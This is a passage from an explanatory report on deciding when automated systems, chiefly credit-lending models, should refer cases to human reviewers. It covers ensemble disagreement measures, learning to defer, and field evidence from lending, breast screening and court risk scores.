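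With the costs assumed in the previous section's example, waiting up to 20 hours is better than applying the default. The longest wait in the lender's queue is about 11 hours, so the default would do more harm than the backlog. For a robotaxi in front of a fire engine, even a few minutes may be too long, so a default that moves the car out of the way is much easier to justify.

A default also covers only the situations its designers had in mind, so permission to cross dark intersections does not help a car that has stopped at the edge of deep water. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

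## Statistical models that refer a case when they disagree

The lender in the previous section referred every application on which its models disagreed, without considering whether the review was worth its cost. The basic rule for deciding when to refer a case involves only one model, but it depends on two quantities that the lender can only estimate. Comparing several models can improve both estimates.

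### When a referral is worth its cost

According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), C. K. Chow showed in 1970 how a system should trade errors against abstentions when the loss from each abstention is known. Under Chow's reject rule, a system refers a case when the expected loss from deciding it automatically exceeds the expected loss from referring it.

Suppose a default costs the lender £5,000, refusing someone who would have repaid costs it £500 in lost profit, and a review costs £40. If an applicant's probability of default is p, approving costs £5,000p on average and declining costs £500(1 − p). The two costs are equal when p is about 9.1%, so an automatic system should approve below that threshold and decline above it. Its expected loss is greatest at the threshold, at about £455.

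If reviewers never made mistakes, a referral would cost only £40. That is cheaper than approving when p is above 0.8%, and cheaper than declining when p is below 92%, so the lender would refer almost everyone. Real reviewers remove only part of the expected loss from an automatic decision. If a reviewer removes a fifth of it, the expected loss must exceed £200 for a referral to save more than it costs.

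| Share of the expected loss that the reviewer removes | Default probabilities worth referring |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8% to 92% |
| Half | 1.6% to 84% |
| A fifth | 4% to 60% |
| A tenth | 8% to 20% |
| Less than about 9% | None |

These limits reflect only the lender's costs. If the lender valued a wrong refusal at £2,000 to allow for the harm to the applicant, the reviewer who removes a fifth of the loss would be worth using up to a default probability of 90% instead of 60%.

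The lender has to estimate both the default probability and the share of the loss that a review would remove. Disagreement between the models makes the estimate of the default probability more doubtful. It may also be a sign that an underwriter could find something useful in the file.

### Measuring disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers a system combines. Suppose the lender has an ensemble of three models and approves applicants with default probabilities below 9.1%. Three applicants receive these estimates:

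| Applicant | Estimated default probabilities | Votes to approve | Vote entropy (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Part due to disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8%, 9%, 10% | 2 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.44 | less than 0.001 |
| B | 2%, 5%, 60% | 2 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| C | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of models that favour the most popular decision. It is two-thirds for A and B and 100% for C. Vote entropy measures the same split as the sum of −v log₂ v over the decisions, where v is each decision's share of the votes. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and, for a yes-or-no decision, 1 when they split evenly.

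Votes discard the probabilities, so neither measure distinguishes A from B. A third measure keeps them. The entropy of a single probability is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average probability. Subtracting the average of the models' separate entropies leaves the part that exists because the models differ. For B, the average probability is about 22%, which has an entropy of 0.77. The three models' own entropies average 0.47, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.30.

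A is a close call on which the models almost agree, and their votes split only because of where the cut-off lies. An underwriter who rereads the same records will probably not improve the decision. In B's case, one model has evidently detected something the others missed, or has misread the file, and an underwriter may be able to find out which.

The models agree completely about C, yet they cannot predict at all whether C will default. Doku credits Kendall and Gal with popularising the distinction between uncertainty from limited knowledge and uncertainty from inherent noise. Training on more loans would tend to bring the three estimates for B closer together, but it would not help with C if people with C's records really default half the time.

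What counts as noise depends on the data available to the models. A telephone call to C's employer might show that the job is permanent and cut the default probability to 10%. Declining C automatically has an expected cost of £250, which justifies a review even if the reviewer removes only a fifth of the loss, but a system that refers only disagreements would never send C to an underwriter.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

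Models can be equally accurate overall and still produce different decisions in many individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) formally defines it as occurring when a model's error is within a small tolerance ε of the best model's and the two models produce different decisions for at least one person.

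A conflict over one person is a low threshold, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how common such conflicts are. Both compare a baseline model with all its competitors within the tolerance. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender switched to a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of decisions that at least one competitor would change.

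Suppose a baseline model decides 100 applications and gets 90 right. Each of three competitors changes four of its decisions, correcting two mistakes and making two new ones, and no two competitors change the same decision. All four models are 90% accurate. Replacing the baseline with any one competitor changes four decisions, so the discrepancy is 4%, but twelve decisions change under at least one competitor, so the ambiguity is 12%.

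Real figures can be much higher. Marx and colleagues measured an ambiguity of 44% on the COMPAS data, US records that researchers use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports from the same work that a competing model only 1% less accurate could change over 17% of the predictions. For those people, the prediction depends on which of several similarly accurate models the developer chose.

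*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to probabilities by counting the estimates that change by at least a chosen amount, which would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by risk. It also notes that if a system abstained whenever any competing model disagreed with the baseline, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. On the COMPAS data, that would mean referring 44% of cases. Few organisations could review that many, so practical methods use the balance of votes among many models and ignore a single model that disagrees.

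### Ensembles that abstain

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks that differed only in their random starting values. On German Credit, a public data set with 800 cases, at least two of 24 such networks disagreed on 57% of the test cases. On a larger set of Taiwanese credit records, the figure was 8.2%. Leaving a single case out of the training data produced disagreement on 26% of the German test cases and 3.1% of the Taiwanese ones.

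Their remedy, a selective ensemble, applies a statistical test to the votes of several networks. It answers only if a majority that large would arise at most 5% of the time if each network were equally likely to vote either way, and otherwise abstains. Five networks can never pass this test, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. At least nine of ten networks must agree, or 15 of 20.

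Larger ensembles abstained less often. Ensembles of five abstained on every case. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29.1% of the German cases and 3.9% of the Taiwanese ones, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% and 2.3%. On five other data sets, including medical records and images, ensembles of ten abstained on between 2.6% and 5.9% of cases. In these tests, no two ensembles gave opposite answers on any case.

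The method guarantees consistency, not correctness. With at least 95% probability, the ensemble either abstains or gives the answer that most retrained networks would give, but that answer may be wrong. Black and colleagues' accuracy figures show that on the cases where an ensemble of 20 abstained, a plain majority vote would have been right only about half the time, little better than guessing. But reviewers who saw only those cases would have had no chance to correct about 94% of the majority vote's errors on the Taiwanese data and about two thirds on the German data.

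Networks that make the same decision may also rely on different features to reach it. On the German Credit dataset, pairs of similarly accurate networks shared on average fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a prediction. A lender that explains its refusals could give the same applicant different reasons after a routine retraining.

### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested a similar method on more kinds of model. They drew 101 random samples from the training data, trained a model on each, and measured the self-consistency of every test case, which is the probability that two of the models agree on it. If B₀ models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, out of B in total, the estimate is

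self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The share of model pairs that agree ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. Cooper and colleagues had their ensemble abstain when this share was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to make a prediction.

Nearly a quarter of cases in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency of about 0.5 with random forests, models that combine many decision trees, so the prediction for each of those people was effectively a coin toss. On the Taiwanese credit data, the results depended heavily on the kind of model, and the figures for each kind were lower for women than for men.

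| Kind of model | Cases on which the ensemble abstained | Error of a single model, all cases | Error on the cases the ensemble decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.1–2.5% | 17.8–20.9% | 17.0–20.1% |
| Random forests | 24.0–28.1% | 20.5–23.3% | 12.0–13.9% |
| Decision trees | 56.7–59.9% | 26.8–29.1% | 9.6–11.2% |

For the same borrowers, the abstention rate was about 2% with one method and nearly 60% with another. A high referral rate may therefore mean only that the lender has chosen an unstable kind of model. Logistic regression, which fits a simple weighted formula, hardly changed from one sample to the next but was still wrong on more than a sixth of the cases it decided.

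Cooper and colleagues also combined dozens of models into one by majority vote, built 101 of these combinations, and checked whether the combinations agreed. With random forests on the Taiwanese data, this cut the abstention rate to between 3.9% and 4.7%, but the error on decided cases rose to between 15.8% and 18.3%. The lender could use this method to cut its queue to about a sixth of its length, but it would then automatically decide many cases on which its individual models conflict.

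When the random forests abstained on about a quarter of cases, roughly nine in ten of the errors on the rest were defaults by people the models had agreed would pay. By the lender's figures, a default costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal. The models in this test predicted default less often than it happened. A lender with these costs would use a much lower cut-off for predicting default, which would change both the errors and the cases in dispute.

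These models can also refer some groups more often than others. On a set of US census records called Old Adult, the random forests abstained on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such large gaps elsewhere, and they argue that abstaining more often for one group may be better than deciding its cases arbitrarily. Whether the affected group benefits depends on how long its members wait and how well the reviewers decide.

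### Learning to defer

All the methods so far measure the models' uncertainty but ignore the reviewer, even though a referral helps only if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the system. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, models both the system and the reviewer.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the version that Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to refer a case when the reviewer's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's probability for its best answer. In terms of Chow's rule, the system estimates the benefit of review for each case instead of assuming it is always the same.

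To train such a system, developers need past cases for which they know both the right answer and the reviewer's answer. The model computes a score for each possible answer and one for "refer". Training raises the score of the right answer in every case and the score of "refer" only in cases that the reviewer got right. The system refers a new case if "refer" has the highest score.

The advantage over a disagreement trigger shows up when reviewers are good at some cases and poor at others. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from each of three groups:

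| Group | Do the models agree? | Right if the system decides | Right if the underwriter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | Yes | 80 | 95 |
| Self-employed people | No | 60 | 90 |
| Recent arrivals from abroad | No | 60 | 55 |

With no referrals, the lender decides 200 of the 300 applications correctly. A disagreement trigger refers the second and third groups, which raises the total to 225. A system that has learned the underwriter's strengths refers the first and second groups and gets 245 right with the same number of reviews. It decides the recent arrivals' applications itself, because the underwriter is even less accurate on them than the models are, and it refers the seasonal workers even though the models agree on them.

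The lender would have trouble collecting training data for this system, because it has underwriters' decisions only for the cases it referred. It could ask underwriters to reassess a sample of old loans without telling them the outcome, but their time is expensive, and the sample would leave out everyone the lender had declined.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that needs fewer of these assessments when several experts are available. The method keeps a set of referral rules that fit the answers collected so far. It is most likely to request an expert's answer on a past case when those rules differ most about that expert. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. It does not reduce the number of reviews once the system is in use.

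Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a referral model. For each case, their system lists every answer that remains plausible. It sets the threshold for plausibility on cases with known answers, so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate. If only one answer remains, the system gives it. If several remain, it refers the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. On two image collections, the method needed as few as 8.7% of the expert answers that learning to defer required for similar accuracy.

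This way of picking experts helps little when there are only two possible answers. If both "approve" and "decline" remain plausible, the expert best at telling them apart is the most accurate one overall. The method may be more useful to an accounts department, where a mismatched invoice can have many explanations and staff specialise in different ones.

### When there are too few reviewers

If the lender could review only 100 of the 300 applications in the example, it should choose the self-employed applicants, because a review adds 30 correct decisions in that group and only 15 among the seasonal workers. It would then make 230 correct decisions. With a disagreement trigger that split the 100 reviews evenly between the two disputed groups, it would make 212 or 213.

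Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, proved a general form of this rule. If the lender can ask an expert about at most a fraction β of its cases, it should rank them by how much the expert's input is expected to reduce the loss, and ask only about those above a threshold that keeps the total within β. It should not ask about cases with an expected benefit of zero or less, even if reviewers have time to spare.

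The limit in this theorem applies to the average over all cases, so it does not prevent a surge like the one that misread bank records caused in the previous section. To keep the queue within capacity, the system would have to raise the threshold as cases arrive, but its estimates of the benefit would depend on the faulty data.

Pugnana and colleagues also question whether the system should hand over the whole decision. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The model sees only the first fact and the expert only the second. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and must then guess, so each is right half the time. Any rule that picks one of them to decide is also right half the time. If the expert tells the model the second fact, the model can get every case right.

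The lender might therefore do better to ask the underwriter for a fact instead of a decision. For applicant C, the underwriter could check whether the job is permanent, and a model trained to use that information could revise the 50% estimate. This works only if the lender has recorded such facts for enough past loans to train the model, and it misses anything the underwriter notices that the form has no field for.

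### Reviewers who change

A rule that the lender has fitted to an underwriter's record relies on the underwriter continuing to perform the same way. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its attention checks but became more than ten percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of a session.

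Under Chow's rule, a tired reviewer should receive fewer cases. If an underwriter removes half of the expected loss at 9 a.m. but only a fifth by noon, the range of default probabilities worth referring narrows from 1.6–84% to 4–60%.

Mou and colleagues built a system that makes this adjustment with a neural network. The network updates its estimate of the reviewer's current reliability based on whether the reviewer got the latest referred cases right. The system outperformed ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experiments used simulated reviewers, although some followed the accuracy curves of real people.

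The system needs quick feedback on whether the reviewer was right, and repayment records come far too late. The lender could instead mix a few old applications with known outcomes into the queue each day. But a few cases give little evidence of one person's accuracy on one morning, so the lender would probably learn more by combining many underwriters' results for each hour of the day.

Referral can change how well people decide by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.2% of the training images. When the methods referred about 10% of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. Models' predictions are usually less certain for the rarer outcome because the training data contain fewer examples of it.

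The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had referred. Some participants saw an even mix of the two types of galaxy, and others saw mostly one type. Those with a heavily uneven mix were less accurate on the more common type, whichever it was. Research on airport screening suggests the opposite, that people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and changed correct answers to produce one, as students do when the answer to several exam questions in a row is "A". They base this explanation on exploratory analysis. Classifying galaxies also requires no professional training.

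Whether underwriters would face this problem depends on which cases the models refer. Based on Cooper and colleagues' figures, about 42% of the Taiwanese women whose cases the random forests referred went on to default, compared with 21% of all the women. The method favoured the rarer outcome, so the referred cases were a fairly even mix of the two. Fraud is much rarer than default, so reviewers in fraud detection may still see a long run of honest payments. An employer can at least tell reviewers what mix to expect.

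### When more abstention makes decisions worse

A manager who wants fewer errors may tighten the referral rule so that the system decides only the cases on which its models agree most closely. Doku found that the accuracy of the automatic decisions never falls as the rule tightens if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is on all the cases above that band.

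Suppose the lender sorts its applications into three equal groups by how closely the models agree, and the system is right on 60% of the low-agreement group, 85% of the middle group and 80% of the high-agreement group. If the system decides every case, its accuracy is 75%. Referring the low-agreement group to the underwriters raises its accuracy on the rest to 82.5%. Referring the middle group as well lowers that accuracy to 80% and doubles the number of cases the underwriters receive.

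Doku found that whether this happens depends largely on the source of the uncertainty. When the system was unsure because it had little data on someone, results improved almost steadily as it abstained more, in tests on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage. When conditions had changed since training, a confidence measure based on the amount of data failed. On film ratings split by date, tightening the rule lowered accuracy at three steps, no fewer than when the system abstained at random. Using disagreement within an ensemble, or accounting for how recent the data was, reduced this to one or two steps.

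This matters to a lender at the start of a recession. Its models may have plenty of data on people with steady construction jobs and agree that they are safe, because all the models were trained on data from years in which builders kept their jobs. That agreement is a common-cause failure, and tightening the referral rule would leave the system deciding more of these cases. None of Doku's tests used credit data, and the theorem concerns only the accuracy of automatic decisions, so it does not show whether reviewers decide the referred cases well.

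Doku also tested a common alternative, training a model to recognise exceptional cases directly. He measured how often it ranked a random exception above a random ordinary case, where guessing would score 50%. The score fell from about 71% on the training data to about 62% on new data. A case that was exceptional because last year's model got it badly wrong may not be exceptional this year.

Doku recommends testing for inversion zones before relying on a referral rule, with data that was not used to build the models. The lender should use its most recent completed loans and repeat the test as more loans end, though the result will always lag behind the economy because loans take time to complete.

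### Language models as the voters

A lender might ask several large language models to read documents that its statistical models cannot use, such as a letter explaining missed payments. Language models answer in words, so the system has to put each answer into a category, for example "temporary hardship" or "continuing hardship". It can then calculate vote shares and vote entropy as before.

Asking one language model the same question ten times takes fewer resources than using ten different models, but it measures something narrower. Like the retrained networks of Black and colleagues, the repeated answers can show that an answer depends on chance, but they reveal little about a mistake the model makes every time.

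A different model may catch such an error, but the exam results of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, show that two models often make the same mistake. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the lender can learn more from the comparison if each model also outputs the applicant's monthly income and the reason for the missed payments. Wrong answers about these details can differ, and the differences show the underwriter where the models conflict.

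## Whether people decide the referred cases better

Like learning to defer, every referral scheme depends on the person doing better on the referred cases than the automatic decision that would otherwise apply. The person's average accuracy across all cases matters much less.

Suppose the lender refers 500 applications, and the automatic decision would have been right on 300 of them. If the underwriter overrides 150 decisions and is right on 100 of those, the number of correct decisions rises to 350. If the underwriter then overrides another 100 and is right on only 35, the number falls to 320. When all mistakes are equally bad, overrides of yes-or-no decisions help only if more than half of them are right.

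However, in the earlier example a default costs the lender £5,000 and a wrong refusal costs £500. Changing an approval to a refusal therefore pays if more than about 9% of the affected applicants would have defaulted, while changing a refusal to an approval pays only if fewer than about 9% default. The lender has to judge overrides in each direction separately.

### Arbitration in breast screening

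Many European breast-screening programmes have long used disagreement to decide which cases to refer. Two radiologists separately read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration. A biopsy can show within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, so radiologists get feedback much faster than lenders do.

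In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a panel of radiologists. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. The comparison is strong because it uses the same women for every combination of readers, but all the panels worked at one hospital.

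The last 19 cancers reached the panel only because the AI flagged them. A later analysis of the same study, published in 2025, found that the panel recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. By these figures, the AI sent nearly 1,900 extra women to the panel, which recalled fewer than 90 of them.

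The panel may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag than on a colleague's. But the figures would look the same if the panel treated all flags alike and the AI raised many obvious false alarms alongside a few obvious cancers. The study's detection figures also can't show how many correct AI flags the panel dismissed, because a woman who is not recalled has no biopsy. Some of the missed cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

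Another Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on about 80,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.1 in the double-reading group. The AI group's recall rate was 2.2%, compared with 2.0%, and its radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

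Some of the extra cancers detected at screening may grow too slowly to cause harm, so detecting more is not conclusive. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed. In later results covering about 106,000 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading. This supports the claim that AI-supported screening misses no more cancers than double reading, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

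### Car loans decided by people and by software

In the largest lending experiment, people did worst on the kind of case a lender would be most likely to refer. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, half to the software and half to people, and about 140,000 became loans.

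The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than people's, with a profit rate of 29.1% against 26.4%. They were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the expected size of the error in forecasting its outcome. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but that human results fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans while the software's stayed fairly stable.

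Part of the gap probably reflects how the lender paid its underwriters. According to *Rise of the Machines* (Indarte, 2021), a set of slides about the study, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. Car dealers offer each loan to several lenders, so an underwriter who charges less is more likely to win it. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below that limit. Among loans just below it, those made by the software had a default rate after three years that was 8 percentage points lower than those made by humans.

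Indarte asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate. If so, the result is weaker evidence about people's ability to judge hard cases, and a lender could narrow the gap by changing how it pays underwriters. The experiment compared people with full automation and did not test an underwriter who sees two models' estimates and knows that they conflict.

This is the strongest of the lending studies because the lender assigned applications at random. However, only about 7% of the applications became loans, and the researchers had no data on the rest. Indarte noted that the characteristics of rejected applicants would have helped to confirm that the assignment was really random.

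### When the economy changes suddenly

The car-loan experiment took place in a stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened to automated and human underwriting after the COVID-19 pandemic began, using records on US car loans that 23 lenders had packaged and sold to investors.

These lenders did not assign applications at random, but some automated many more decisions above a particular credit score than below it. Borrowers just above and just below such a cut-off are otherwise similar, so comparing them is close to a random experiment. Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between automated and human-approved loans before the pandemic. Afterwards, defaults on automated loans rose relative to defaults on loans people had approved.

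The cut-offs were at fairly high credit scores, where the earlier experiment had also found little difference in normal times, so the two studies don't conflict. To learn about riskier borrowers, Khoei compared lenders that automated every decision with lenders that used both methods. The fully automated lenders' results worsened more, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison is weaker, because lenders that automate everything may differ from the others in ways that also affect defaults.

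The underwriters may not have become better at predicting who would repay, because they also made smaller loans for shorter periods, which reduces risk for any borrower. Automated loans also became relatively more expensive, and Khoei acknowledges that the higher interest rates may explain some of the additional defaults. Cautious terms are still a better decision for the lender, but it could get some of the same benefit by programming lower limits for a crisis, without referring anyone.

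Lenders with human underwriters moved only a modest number of additional loans to them because existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow. As with the backlogs described earlier, the need for staff rose fastest when hiring was hardest.

Online lenders to small businesses had a different fallback, which was to offer fewer loans or none. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) used daily records from a platform that connected businesses with these lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet later that month, loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their own peak, and many lenders stopped operating on the platform.

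Until they stopped lending, the lenders barely changed their terms for businesses more exposed to the pandemic. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their old models until they recognised that the models no longer worked. Banks, which also rely on relationships with borrowers, continued to lend. The study measures the supply of credit, so it doesn't show whether the loans these lenders didn't make would have been repaid, or whether underwriters would have chosen well among the applicants.

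These studies suggest that difficult statistical predictions may be poor candidates for human review in normal times. In a sudden crisis, however, people at a lender may know about layoffs that aren't reflected in any model's training data. The models may still agree in a crisis, so the lender would need a trigger for referral other than disagreement, such as a jump in unemployment in the applicant's industry.

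### Letting people adjust the model's answer

An underwriter who receives a referral usually sees some model output, so experiments that give people discretion over a model's recommendation come closer to the lender's situation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit and used a credit-scoring platform that recommended a limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave some suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

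Suppliers with the slider had larger falls in credit risk across their customers and larger increases in future orders. The 2019 draft, *Machine + Man*, describes the experiment, which covered 428 suppliers, half of them with the slider. Suppliers who had it did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. The improvement in credit risk came only from private companies with no public accounts or social media presence, about which a supplier might have information the model lacked.

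The draft found that the slider led to worse credit risk but more orders when several suppliers competed for a customer. Those suppliers may have knowingly accepted risk to win business, and judging their overrides only by late payments would count that choice as a mistake.

Random assignment again makes the result credible, but the data covered only five months. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Some of the measured improvement was in the platform's own credit scores, which predict payment. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board.

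At a Chinese lender, an AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer then interviewed the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on about 18,500 loans with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. The paper's introduction describes the officers' average contribution as positive, but its results show that officers reduced profit on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Although they did slightly better than the model on 52% of loans, a few very bad loans pulled the average down.

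Even that average is uncertain. The model recommended refusing 61% of these loans. It still produced terms for them, and the calculation appears to credit it with profit on them. The sample also contains no applications that officers refused. The differences between officers' decisions are more informative. Officers' profits relative to the model's were higher when they recorded information such as a family's willingness to help with repayment. They were lower when an officer came from the borrower's home town, lagged behind colleagues in loan approvals, or worked during the busiest hours.

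In July 2024, the company began including the quality of approved loans in officers' performance reviews. After that, officers' additional information became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less harm. But fatigue and distrust of the model did more harm, so better incentives could solve only part of the problem.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes another field experiment on loan applications, in which people and an algorithm together outperformed either alone. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse, as it did for the underwriter in the opening example.

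Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's stated reasons were inconsistent with one another. Showing them those reasons did not make them disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. This supports the earlier suggestion that underwriters should see the inputs behind the models' estimates.

An override may add little if the person has no new information. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined bank managers who could change a scorecard's risk ratings for loans. Using mainly financial data, simple algorithms could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, so the bank might have obtained most of those ratings without the managers. But high accuracy is easier to reach when many ratings stay the same, and the ratings the algorithms missed may include cases in which a manager knew something important.

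| Study | Comparison | Strength of the design | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Human underwriters and full automation | Strong: the lender assigned applications at random | No data on refused applicants; underwriters' pay affected their choices |
| Khoei | The same two methods before and during a crisis | Fairly strong near the credit-score cut-offs, weaker between lenders | Loan terms changed as well as the choice of borrowers |
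| Ben-David and colleagues | Online lending before and during a crisis | Good daily evidence on loan offers | No data on repayment |
| Costello and colleagues | More and less discretion over a model | Strong: the researchers assigned the slider at random | Short period; business credit only |

None of these four studies tested people on cases selected because two models disagreed. The complex car loans are the closest equivalent, and the results for them count against referral. The evidence for referral is better where the person can get information the models lack.

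### Judges who override risk scores

US courts provide evidence on overrides by experienced professionals. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail. Many courts give the judge a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, sometimes with a recommendation.

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, which an average over all the judges would have hidden.

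*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes how researchers studied how the better judges differed from the weaker ones by adding details from case reports to a model of the judges' decisions. These details included homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. They improved the model's predictions for the better judges but worsened them for the weaker judges. This suggests that the better judges used relevant facts the risk score had left out.

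A lender could similarly send disputed applications to the underwriters whose overrides have helped most, but it would need a long record to identify them. An underwriter with a 50% chance of being right on each override will still get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so a lender relying on records that short would often pick underwriters who had only been lucky.

People may also override mostly in one direction. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same risk in lending. If a model favours approving an applicant but marks the prediction as uncertain, a reviewer may treat the mark as a reason to refuse. If reviewers refuse members of a protected group,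 such as an ethnic minority, more often in this way, those members can end up worse off than if the model had decided alone. The paper's argument is based on hypothetical scenarios, so a lender would have to check its own overrides to see whether this happens.

### Automation bias

People also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong output they could have corrected. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's answer without checking it enough. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

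The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. The test included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as AI quality improves, so a highly accurate system may produce worse joint decisions than a less accurate one that keeps people alert. Referral reduces this risk to some extent because the person knows the case is doubtful. But an underwriter who also sees a recommended decision may still accept it.

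Laboratory studies of predictions about defendants give reason to doubt that hiding the algorithm's recommendation would help. *Man and machine* reports that participants in one experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people with advice ignored some good recommendations and were significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone, but they were still more accurate than people without advice.

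The lender could instead ask underwriters to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, much as two radiologists read a mammogram separately before arbitration. Underwriters would still benefit from the advice, and the lender could see how often it changed their minds. The extra step takes time, so it might be practical only for a sample of cases or for the largest loans.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

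Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that many such policies wrongly assume officials can notice bad output and override it. In the research he cites, people judged algorithms' output poorly and usually departed from it at the wrong times.

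Green also worries that if an agency can point to an official who could have intervened, it may find it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame that official when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead.

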